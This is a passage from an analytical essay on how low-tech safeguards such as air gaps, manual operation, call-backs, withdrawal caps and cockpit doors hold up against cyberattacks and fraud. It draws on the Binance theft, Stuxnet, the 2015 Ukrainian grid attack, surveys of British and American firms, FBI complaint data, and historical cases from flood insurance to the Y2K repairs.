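On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The attack began in June, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers.

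*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own internal AI tool. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) also reports that the AI tool was Binance's. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post in November 2026, argued that only the use of this tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. On his view, AI mattered more as a weakness in Binance's systems than as something the attackers brought with them.

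Segal may be right, but outsiders can't easily check. The thieves may have used language models to write to the engineers or prepare software, and a list of stages would show neither use. A useful test is whether the theft would have failed without the AI tool. That depends on what else the attackers could reach from the first two computers.

An earlier theft suggests the Binance hackers might have found another way. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI also linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by compromising the computer of a developer at one of its software suppliers. No AI tool is known to have mattered in that theft. The Binance theft was about four times as large, but that may be because more money was within reach.

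A cap on withdrawals would have limited the theft however much AI contributed to it. Binance reported that the thieves were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, while its staff tried to lock down systems and freeze withdrawals. If the $6.3 billion left evenly over four hours, it left at about $1.6 billion an hour. A limit of $100 million an hour, which no one could change from a single engineer's computer, would have held the loss to about $400 million.

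The right withdrawal cap for a real exchange would be much harder to set. Customers withdraw huge sums when prices crash, and an exchange that made them wait could look insolvent and start a run. A lower cap for new addresses than for familiar ones would reduce that problem, though thieves could spread the money over many new addresses.

Binance has said it rebuilt the affected systems and revoked the engineers' credentials. It is also spending more on AI-enabled detection and planning a fund for security research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Better detection would help if it caught the attackers early in their months of preparation. On the day of the attack, money kept leaving after Binance had detected it, so Binance also needed a way to stop the withdrawals.

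As a low-tech barrier against such thefts, exchanges already hold part of their money in "cold storage", where the secret keys that move it sit on devices with no network connection. But the money has to come out sometimes, and Bybit lost its $1.5 billion from cold storage during a routine transfer. Several people approved what their screens showed as a normal transaction, but they all relied on the same tampered software, much as Molesini and Tramarin relied on the same story.

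### Air gaps in practice

Industrial plants have the same difficulty with isolated machines. In a waterworks, small computers called controllers open valves and run pumps, operators watch them on screens, and a database stores the pressures and flows. Engineers call these systems operational technology. With a true air gap, no cable, radio link or modem connects them to the internet or to the office network, where staff read email and send bills. If the accounts department wants last month's flow figures, someone has to print them or carry them across on a drive.

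Many managers who believe they have an air gap have a firewall, which is software or a device that lets approved traffic through. Sean McGurk, then a cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in 2011 that the department's staff had made hundreds of assessments at private companies and had never found a control network fully separate from the business network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and 250 in extreme cases. The figures are old, and the companies that asked for an assessment may not be typical, but plants have had many more reasons to add connections since then.

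Isolation commonly fails in three ways: somebody carries in an infected drive, a contractor plugs in a laptop that has been on other networks, or a forgotten link stays in place. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a forgotten link. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which was spreading across the internet with no particular target, got into the plant's network through a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a computer display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and staff still had older analogue instruments that the worm couldn't affect.

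Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, was designed to get into an isolated network. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel built it to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network had no internet connection. It spread on USB drives, among other ways. The security firm Symantec traced the infections it could see back to five organisations in Iran, and later research identified several of these as industrial contractors. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an early version into the plant.

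The software made centrifuges run at damaging speeds. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 around that time, according to estimates based on international inspectors' reports. The operators' screens still showed normal readings during the attack, so staff had no reason to take over by hand. Manual fallback therefore depends on at least one gauge that doesn't get its reading from the computer it checks.

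Air gaps are useful even though Stuxnet crossed one. The gap forced the attackers to find human carriers, wait for months and write software that could work without instructions from outside. Stuxnet also used four Windows flaws that were unknown to Microsoft, which was very unusual in 2010. AI has since made such flaws much easier to find, so getting something physically into the building is now a larger part of the difficulty.

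### What isolation costs in data and upkeep

The main cost of an air gap is fixed, but its size depends on how much work the operator now does remotely. Suppose staff at a small water utility fix 200 faults a year without visiting the site, and each would otherwise need a two-hour round trip at $45 an hour. Isolation would add $18,000 a year in labour, before fuel and vehicles. If a successful attack would cost the utility $1 million and isolation stops 90% of attacks, isolation would break even at an attack rate of 2% a year.

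The labour figure leaves out slower repairs. An engineer who can see a pressure drop from home may shut a valve before a street floods, but an isolated utility may not learn of the problem until a resident reports it. The utility also loses the manufacturer's remote support and the continuous data that helps predict when a pump will fail. Isolated computers tend to miss security updates, so malware from an infected drive can exploit old flaws that remain unpatched.

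A one-way link, or data diode, avoids some of these drawbacks. This hardware can send data out of the control network but has no physical means of receiving any. The office gets its flow figures and the manufacturer can watch the pump, but neither can send a command. Repairs still require a visit, and staff have to carry updates in on a drive, preferably after scanning it on a separate machine.

### Running the plant by hand

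When intruders get in, the harm depends largely on whether staff can work without the computers. On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. At one of them, operators watched the attackers use the cursor to open circuit breakers. Staff could log in remotely without a second form of identification.

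Power was back within about six hours because the distributors sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The attackers had also damaged equipment linking the control rooms to the substations, and more than two months later crews were still operating some breakers manually. Ukraine's older equipment was an advantage in the recovery. American engineers who studied the attack warned that parts of the US grid were more automated and might be slower to recover.

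Operators elsewhere have had mixed results:

| Incident | What the attackers reached | What staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, aluminium maker, March 2019 | Office and plant computers in many countries | Ran many plants from paper, with help from retired workers | Reduced output for weeks; losses of about $70 million |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | Office computers, not the pipeline controls | Shut the pipeline as a precaution; ran one smaller line by hand for a time | Nearly six days without normal fuel deliveries |
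| Water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | A pressure controller on the internet with a default password | Switched the station to manual | No interruption to water |
| Risevatnet dam, Norway, April 2025 | A valve control behind a weak password | Closed the valve after about four hours | Extra water released; no damage |

Colonial's pipeline controls were apparently untouched, but the company couldn't be sure of that when it found the attack, so it shut the pipeline down. Its office network and pipeline controls were too closely connected for managers to cut one off and trust the other. Aliquippa's staff could switch to manual operation because the station still had manual controls and somebody on duty knew how to use them.

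Norsk Hydro's retired workers remembered how to do the work on paper. A company that relies on such people has to replace their knowledge when they are no longer available, and this is the main ongoing burden. Drills can pass the knowledge on, but each one takes staff away from normal work to practise a slower method.

Falling back also lowers the quality of the service. American hospitals go back to paper records when ransomware attacks take down their computers. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that these attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Many other patients presumably lived because the hospitals stayed open.

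### Poland's wind farms and the official advice

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and a manufacturer. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, published a report a month later. At the farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that links each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, though they kept generating electricity.

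The farms had internet-facing devices that accepted a password without a second factor, and some equipment still had default credentials. At the heating plant, security software, which is not a low-tech safeguard, blocked the destructive program, so heat kept flowing. CERT Polska suspected that the attackers had used a language model to write part of a different destructive program, deployed at the manufacturer. If so, the model may have saved them some hours of programming, but a second login factor would have been as useful against this program as against one written by hand.

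American agencies had already published matching advice in *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (May 2025). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and two other departments told operators to take control systems off the public internet, change default passwords at once, secure any remote access, separate office networks from control networks, and practise running the plant by hand. The agencies explained that attackers could find exposed equipment with simple search tools, so the advice was aimed at crude attacks as much as skilled ones.

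Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a slightly different approach in *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology*, published in January 2026. It accepts that operators will connect their plants for good business reasons, and asks them to justify each connection, keep as few as possible, and let the plant start connections outwards instead of accepting them from outside. It also asks every operator to have a plan for cutting the plant off in an emergency. An operator with a tested plan can have remote monitoring in normal times and an air gap when it needs one, but only if staff notice the attack soon enough to disconnect, which they wouldn't with something like Stuxnet.

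### Why cases make every missing check look decisive

A reader who knows how the Fideuram fraud ended can hardly believe that Molesini didn't treat the unfamiliar number as a warning. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, people who were told how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who weren't told, and most didn't realise how much the knowledge had influenced them. Executives do change their phones, and Molesini may have had dozens of genuine messages from unfamiliar numbers in his career that never made the news.

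The missing check also looks decisive because a case report describes only the path the attack took. If Molesini had phoned Messina, this attempt would almost certainly have failed. The fraudsters might then have tried Tramarin alone, or another bank, so the call would have helped Italian banks as a group less than it helped Fideuram.

Prevented attacks rarely become published cases. If a clerk phones the boss, learns that there was no request and deletes the email, probably nobody writes it down. The Ferrari attempt became public because people who knew about it spoke to a reporter. Even successful thefts can stay hidden for months. Molesini resigned on 12 March for what Fideuram called personal reasons, and the public learnt of the fraud on 25 September. Published cases therefore overrepresent failures and large losses, and probably also attacks that used AI, because AI makes a better headline.

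Early accounts can also be wrong. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had briefly raised the amount of lye in the town's water to about 100 times the normal level before an operator reversed the change. Security advisers cited the case for years as a reason to isolate waterworks. The FBI later said it had not been able to confirm that an intrusion caused the change, and a former city manager said in 2023 that an employee had probably made a mistake. Reports also get smaller details wrong. Il Post describes the victim of the Hong Kong video fraud as a major financial institution, but it was Arup, which designs buildings and bridges.

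Even a complete set of incident reports would not show how well a safeguard works, because that also requires counting the safeguards at firms that were not robbed. Suppose that 90 of 100 robbed firms had no call-back rule. If 90 of every 100 similar firms also have no such rule, the reports give no evidence that call-backs help. If only 50 of every 100 similar firms have none, firms without the rule were robbed at nine times the rate of firms with it.

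## Surveys and complaint data: which safeguards are in place

Surveys can show how many ordinary firms have a given safeguard. For its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had the polling company Ipsos question 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by phone. Ipsos chose the firms at random, spoke to whoever was most responsible for cyber security, and weighted the answers to match British businesses by size, sector and region. The survey excludes sole traders.

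### Basic defences in British firms

| What DSIT counted | All businesses | 50 to 249 staff | 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any requirement for two-factor login, on the network or in applications | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| A policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Staff training or awareness sessions in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Backups, in the cloud or elsewhere | 88% | 95% | 90% |
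| A formal plan for responding to incidents | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| A business continuity plan that covers cyber security | 33% | 73% | 85% |

The first column mostly describes firms with fewer than ten staff, because they far outnumber the rest. Of these, 43% require two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) and 14% train their staff. Some gaps are sensible. For example, a café whose owner makes every payment doesn't need a second approver, though the owner can still fall for a fake supplier. But the 53% of businesses that don't report two-factor login come to about 750,000 firms, based on DSIT's estimate of the total number.

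Because of the wording, the figures overstate how well firms are protected. They count a firm that requires two-factor login for one application the same as a firm that requires it everywhere, and a code sent by text message the same as a hardware key. The share of firms whose logins would withstand a convincing fake login page must therefore be below 47%, perhaps far below.

The previous edition, for which Ipsos questioned 2,180 businesses in late 2024, found that 40% used two-factor login, 32% had the 14-day policy and 19% provided training. Only the rise in two-factor login since then was statistically significant, and it came largely from the smallest firms. Among firms with 10 to 49 staff, the share with a written security policy fell from 59% to 52% between the two surveys, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. DSIT makes so many comparisons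 that some will look significant by chance, but it is plausible that small firms adopt a safeguard one year and let it lapse the next.

DSIT's list of 15 rules and controls does not include call-backs or second approvers. The closest item is an agreed process for staff to follow with fraudulent emails, which 58% of businesses have. This process helps only if someone has already recognised the email as fraudulent.

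### Call-backs on paper and in practice

Finance staff at large American companies report that call-backs are nearly universal. The Association for Financial Professionals, a US trade body, surveyed 465 corporate treasury staff in January 2026 (AFP 2026). It found that 94% of their organisations have a rule that staff confirm a transfer request by phoning an authorised contact on a number from official records. The same share require a senior manager to approve payments above a set amount, and 42% use passcodes known only to the two parties. About 59% of respondents work for organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, so the survey is weak evidence about small firms.

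Among the larger of these organisations that experienced payment fraud in 2025, 66% still lost money. These losses don't prove that call-backs fail, because fraudsters most often targeted cheques, and a call-back doesn't stop somebody from stealing a cheque from the post and altering it.

The respondents' own stories in AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) are more worrying. Several describe staff who skipped the call-back or confirmed the request by email, sometimes in the thread the fraudster had started. At another company, the accounts staff phoned, but used the number in the fraudster's email. Two accidents prevented a loss. The company's system failed to record the new bank details properly, so the first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster complained, the company sent a wire, which bounced because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires.

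A company like that may well have a correct call-back policy and would say so in the survey. If staff at the 94% of organisations with the rule skipped one call in three, only about 63% of requests would get a proper check. Equifax, which updated most of its systems in 2017 but missed the one attackers got in through, could also have given a good answer to a question about its policy.

Respondents' ratings don't establish how well the safeguards work either. Respondents rated call-backs highest among the eight measures AFP asked about, with 63% calling them very effective. But 84% rated staff training effective or very effective, although it barely reduced clicks in the hospital trial.

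The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work in an AI context. These surveys don't provide that evidence because they only count the organisations that have a measure. Some safeguards have no reliable count either. Outsiders don't know whether most DNA manufacturers screen their orders, and DSIT's list of controls leaves out air gaps and manual operation.

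### The reasons firms give

DSIT asked 267 businesses without cyber insurance why they had none. Insurance is not a low-tech safeguard, but the answers give some idea of how firms decide. Respondents could give several reasons:

- 39% were not aware of such insurance.
- 34% said it was not a budget priority.
- 27% said their leaders were not interested.
- 19% found it too expensive.
- 13% saw no need or no relevant risk.

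Few firms said the risk was too small, which is the reason the theory of rational waiting would suggest. But an owner who thinks the risk is small has no reason to look into insurance or budget for it, so the most common answers also fit that theory. Owners are also unlikely to tell an interviewer that the losses would fall on someone else.

Firms gave more specific reasons in DSIT's follow-up interviews. A small care business couldn't find £18,000 for new computers. A manufacturer runs its machines on old software that can't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security standard. A wholesaler bought a new customer database even though a member of staff had warned that it didn't support multi-factor login. Customer convenience also matters. In Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), a survey of 403 American financial institutions, respondents named call-backs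 and PIN codes as remedies for wire fraud, but one large credit union complained that tighter security means more inconvenience for account holders.

The losses firms report would not persuade many of them to spend more. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and only 5% put it above £4,000. About 3% of businesses suffered a fraud resulting from a breach, and one in ten of those victims put the cost above £12,000. A firm with a 3% yearly chance of losing £12,000 would lose £360 a year on average, which is less than the $750 cost of even the narrow call-back rule in the earlier example. But DSIT warns that a survey of this size measures rare, very expensive incidents poorly, and those are the main reason for a large company to have the rule.

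### After an attack or a warning

Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 61% told DSIT they had acted to prevent another, most often by training staff or changing staff roles. The rest may have had little to fix, since about half of the affected businesses had seen only phishing attempts. DSIT gives no matching figure for businesses that identified none, some of which must also have improved their defences that year.

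Businesses seem less likely to make changes after advice than after an attack. When interviewers named several government campaigns and guides, 58% of businesses recalled at least one, and 38% of those had changed something as a result. The gap between that 38% and the 61% for attacks fits the experiments in which people gave less weight to written odds than to their own experience. It is weak evidence, though, because the two groups answered different questions and larger firms report more attacks.

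Firm size also makes it hard to tell whether attacked firms adopt more safeguards. Large firms have more safeguards, but they also attract more attackers and have more people watching for attacks. DSIT found that 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, against 42% of those with fewer than ten staff. Banks show the same pattern. According to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, 47% of national banks and more than a third of midsize banks had changed their processes in response to deepfakes or similar AI deception, and larger institutions were also more likely to have encountered it.

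Several of DSIT's interviewees said that news of large attacks, including some on retailers, had made their boards ask more questions. But the share of businesses that trained staff didn't change.

### Polls by companies that sell protection

Estimates of how many institutions have faced a deepfake vary widely. In a poll by Tandem (2026), an American compliance software company, 25% of respondents reported a suspected or confirmed attempt at AI impersonation, 52% reported none and 21% didn't know. Only about 8% were highly confident that their employees could spot one. According to *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026), most had not yet held an exercise to practise their response.

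Tandem's "one in four" figure comes from a poll of 85 people during its own webinar about deepfakes. People who had already encountered a deepfake were probably more likely to attend, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. In AFP's survey, 7% of the organisations that had experienced payment fraud listed a deepfake attempt among the sources. Tandem asked about any impersonation and AFP only about payment fraud, but the gap is too wide to treat "one in four" as a reliable rate for banks.

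Sponsors and respondents tend to bias survey results in opposite directions. A company that sells protection benefits if its customers look unprepared. *Deepfake fraud surges*, from the fraud-detection software company SAS, reported that only 7% of organisations were firmly ready for deepfake fraud. Treasury staff, by contrast, would rather not admit that their own controls are missing. The figures of 94% with call-backs and 7% who feel ready could therefore both describe much the same group of companies. AFP also has a sponsor, the bank Truist, which advertises its fraud services in the survey report, although AFP's researchers take sole responsibility for the questions and conclusions.

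### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, the first year for which the FBI reported such a count. They accounted for about 2% of all complaints and $893 million of the nearly $21 billion in losses.

| Type of crime | All complaints | All losses | AI complaints | AI losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
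| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 22,364 | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |

The FBI applies the AI label when the information reported refers to AI, so the count depends mostly on what victims know. A clerk who paid after hearing a cloned voice, and never learnt that it was cloned, would report an ordinary fraud. Such cases are probably common, since listeners in the laboratory usually took a clone for the real speaker. Victims also can't tell whether a scammer wrote a fluent email alone or with a language model.

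The label can also include too many cases, since somebody who lost money in a fake "AI trading" scheme would mention AI even if the swindlers had used none. This could inflate the investment figure, which makes up 71% of the AI losses. The FBI is probably right that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But it bases this on the gap between that $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams, which is poor evidence because investment scams took billions of dollars a year before these tools were common.

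The FBI's count of $30 million in losses from AI-related business email compromise in 2025 is almost certainly too low. The gang in the November 2026 indictment alone allegedly stole about $129 million, more than four times as much. Some of the alleged thefts may fall outside that year or outside the United States, but 135 complaints is still surprisingly few. The average loss in those complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. AI may make the frauds larger, or companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so discover that AI was used.

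Even if only one in ten business victims of AI-enabled fraud recognised and mentioned the use of AI, it would have been involved in about 1,350 cases, or 5% of complaints about business email compromise.

Many victims never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate seems to be the FBI's AI figure multiplied by the same factor as the total. If so, it accounts for victims who didn't report but not for those who reported without knowing that AI was involved.

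A call-back or a second approver in an accounts department addresses business email compromise, which accounts for about 3% of the AI-related losses the FBI counted. Most of the rest came from individuals who believed they were investing, and about 74% of all the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency. The investment victims often have no real executive or relative to call and check with, so a payment delay, during which the bank calls them, is more likely to help them.

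## Past safeguards that came after attacks, and how long they took

British businesses were more likely to report making changes after an attack than after government advice, but the survey asked the two groups different questions. Studies of floods and data thefts are a better test of whether damage prompts action, because researchers could follow the same towns and companies before and after. If institutions invest only once attacks are frequent, they should respond strongly to a long run of small disasters but very little to a single one.

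### What a flood does to insurance sales

Flood insurance, like a safeguard, requires a small, certain payment every year against a large loss that may never come. American homeowners choose each year whether to buy it, and the federal programme that sets the price doesn't raise it after a flood, so a jump in sales reflects a change in what homeowners believe. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, counted policies across the country over 18 years, during which presidents declared 643 flood disasters. Some places are likelier to flood than others, but the year a flood comes is close to random, so Gallagher could compare flooded communities with similar ones that had stayed dry.

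Flood insurance take-up rose by up to 9% in the flooded communities and then declined steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. A second flood produced the same jump and the same decline. Among these officially declared disasters, take-up rose no more after expensive floods than after cheaper ones.

Most communities have decades of flood records and public maps of the risk, so homeowners had little reason to learn so much from one flood. Gallagher simulated people who gave 50 years of floods their proper weight, and their beliefs did not change the way insurance sales did. The pattern in sales could come from people forgetting floods or from people moving house. Insurance did fall back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. A firm may similarly lose the lessons of a fraud when the treasurer who lived through it takes another job.

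Communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with one that was bought about a third as much extra insurance as the flooded community did. Distance from the flood made no difference, and neither did a similar history of floods. Local news therefore led people to buy insurance even when they had suffered no damage, but those with the most to learn from the flood did not respond more than others. A bank that wants its customers to adopt call-backs might persuade more of them with the story of a local victim than with an attack rate.

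These buyers were households, and flood insurance pays for damage but doesn't prevent it. Most of them paid 30% to 40% more than their expected damage, so letting a policy lapse was not necessarily foolish. Gallagher suggests contracts that last several years or renew automatically, which would keep people at the level of coverage they choose just after a flood. Some safeguards, such as steel doors, stay in place after people stop worrying, but others, such as call-backs, depend on a clerk deciding to make them every time.

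### Voters and prevention

Elected governments may have a further reason to wait. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential votes in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county over the three years before each election. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief, but on average gained none from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

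Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They found that 1% more spending on preparedness went with only about 0.1% less damage, but disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year, so that 0.1% was more than eight times the extra spending. A government can't use this average to predict the return on its next billion dollars, because the best projects probably come first.

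They suggest several reasons why voters don't respond to spending on preparedness. Relief reaches people as payments, while preparedness mostly produces things that everyone shares. A flood wall may not prevent any damage until the president who paid for it has left office. And nobody sees the damage the wall prevents, just as nobody sees the fraud that a call-back stops.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't want prevention. In their large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and they favoured candidates who had pursued it. The respondents were not a random sample, and they didn't have to give anything up to support prevention in a survey. Actual votes are better evidence, and ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often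 as other measures.

Both findings can be right if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues suspect this, and cite work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If so, politicians who want credit for safeguards have to publicise them, and publicity could change the incentives, as could more frequent disasters.

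### Companies after a breach

Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, examined 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. They matched each victim with a firm of similar size in the same industry that had not reported an attack, and used a commercial database to see which security products each group had before and after the attacks.

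| Average per firm | Victims, 2018 | Victims, 2022 | Other firms, 2018 | Other firms, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core kinds of security product, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Security functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Number of security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

Firms with a reported attack broadened their defences more than the others did. Only they added core products, which are firewalls, login management, protection for individual machines and systems that gather security alerts. But the firms without a reported attack also doubled their number of products, which doesn't fit the claim that firms act only after an attack. Part of that growth may not be real, because the database changed its product categories between the two years. The gap between the groups is safer evidence, though the gap in the total number of products could be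 due to chance.

The database also can't show whether anyone adopted a call-back rule or practised working on paper. Job advertisements are another source of evidence on what firms do. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, found that firms were two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs after a breach, and that the effect was strongest three months later. Thefts of paper records had no such effect, so the breach itself probably caused the hiring. Advertising for lawyers and public relations staff rose by a similar amount. In a later version of the study, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches*, the public relations jobs came sooner.

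Bana and colleagues measured news coverage and Google searches about each breach, and found that firms under heavy scrutiny shifted their hiring towards security staff. But most breaches get little attention, and the research they review finds that a listed company's share price typically falls by about 0.3% and soon recovers. When customers and investors barely react, a firm has little reason to do more than manage its public relations.

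Oyima-Antseleve (2023) found that some managers at listed companies improved their defences, bought cyber insurance or set cash aside before any breach. Insurance tended to replace better defences. In that case, the firm protects its own accounts, but the customers whose data it holds are no safer.

### Cockpit doors

On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over four American airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. US rules already required such aircraft to have a lockable cockpit door, but didn't require it to withstand a determined attack. Within a month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed airlines to add internal locks, which it later made compulsory (FAA, 2005). Congress ordered stronger doors in November. The FAA published the standard in January 2002, without first asking for public comment, and gave airlines until 9 April 2003 to comply.

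The new door had to stop handgun bullets and grenade fragments and withstand a blow of 300 joules, 50 percent more than the toughest level in an existing US standard for doors. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA claimed full compliance on the deadline, 19 months after the attacks, with doors on 5,800 aircraft in the United States and 10,000 worldwide.

The FAA could move quickly because much of the design work already existed. According to the FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002), specialists from industry and several governments formed a working group in 1999 that considered how to protect cockpits from intruders. So experts had seen the need before the attack, but no government had yet ordered airlines to pay for the doors.

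The doors were harder to build and more expensive than planned. A door that keeps intruders out must still let air through if the plane suddenly loses pressure, and Walker, an aviation reporter, described how the FAA struggled to find a design that did both. Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* gives the official forecast as $12,000 to $17,000 per door and at most $120.7 million in total over ten years, including extra fuel. Airlines paid between $23,000 and $55,000 per door. Even at the lowest price, 5,800 doors cost about $133 million.

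The doors were still a bargain by the usual standard. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) estimates that they cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while undercover armed air marshals cost $180 million. US regulators typically accept $1 million to $10 million. The underlying estimates, quoted in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), are that doors cut the risk by 16.67% for $40 million a year and marshals by 1.67% for $900 million.

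Those percentages are judgements and could be wrong. The figures imply about 300 deaths a year without the measures, or one attack on the scale of 2001 every decade. If such attacks came only once in 125 years, the doors would still just pass, at a cost of $10 million per life saved. The marshals would fail even with an attack every year, at about $18 million per life saved.

Stewart and Mueller considered only hijackings like those of 2001, but the cockpit doors also created a new danger. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people. On Stewart and Mueller's assumptions, the American doors take three years to save that many lives. US airlines already required a second crew member in the cockpit whenever a pilot stepped out, but Germanwings did not have this rule, even though it cost nothing.

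Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers took over or tried to take over more than 130 American aircraft, and the government responded mainly by searching passengers rather than requiring stronger cockpit doors. The FAA did not require airlines to screen everyone until January 1973, two months after hijackers threatened to crash a plane into a nuclear reactor in Tennessee. In December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France jet in Algiers, and French officials believed they meant to crash it in Paris. Commandos stormed the plane in Marseille, but airlines still kept their old doors. The far higher death toll of the 2001 attacks led Congress to take the decision away from the airlines.

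### Chip cards in American shops

Payment card fraud involves frequent small thefts rather than a single catastrophe. A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be reused. French banks had put chips on their cards by the early 1990s, and Britain had largely switched by 2006. The United States kept the stripe, and by 2015 it had roughly half the world's card fraud but about a quarter of the world's card spending.

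Chip cards spread slowly because shops would have had to buy the new card readers, while the bank that had issued the original card usually paid when a thief used a counterfeit in a shop. Banks also gained little from issuing chips that few shops could read. In 2011 Visa announced a liability shift, and the other big networks followed. From October 2015, whichever side had not adopted chips would pay for counterfeits.

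Visa counted about 392,000 American shops accepting chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3.1 million by the end of 2018, roughly two-thirds of all shops. It reported that losses from counterfeit cards had fallen by 76% at the shops that had switched. Visa wanted the programme to look successful, but these losses clearly fell.

Thieves also moved online, where a chip doesn't help. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud with cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total losses therefore went up in that first year. Online shopping was growing anyway, so chips can't account for the whole rise in remote fraud.

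In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, which then brought forward its own switch to chip cards. But Visa had set the date for the US switch two years before the theft. Petrol stations show how much the date mattered. Because replacing pumps is expensive, the card networks gave stations until 2017, then 2020, and finally April 2021. Many stations kept the old readers until that last deadline, nearly ten years after Visa's announcement.

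Frequent fraud seems to have been necessary for this change, since without it the liability shift would have cost shops nothing. It wasn't sufficient, because Americans had put up with fraud for more than 20 years after French banks showed how to reduce it. Britain's compulsory refunds for scam victims fit the same explanation, because the banks that received stolen money improved most once they had to pay half of the refunds.

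### Safeguards that came first

Famous safeguards are a biased sample, because when a safeguard prevents the first disaster, there is no event to remember. A fair test would start with a list of threats and count how many had a safeguard before anyone was hurt.

The largest safeguard built in advance is probably the repair of computers for the year 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 2000 would look like 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager published a well-known warning in 1993, and the US Commerce Department later estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Little went wrong on the day, but the few failures show that the flaw was real. An American spy satellite system stopped working for hours, and a laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

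People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few failures, but they may have relied less on old software or benefited from corrected programs that others had paid for. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs, which is Healy and Malhotra's explanation for why prevention wins no votes.

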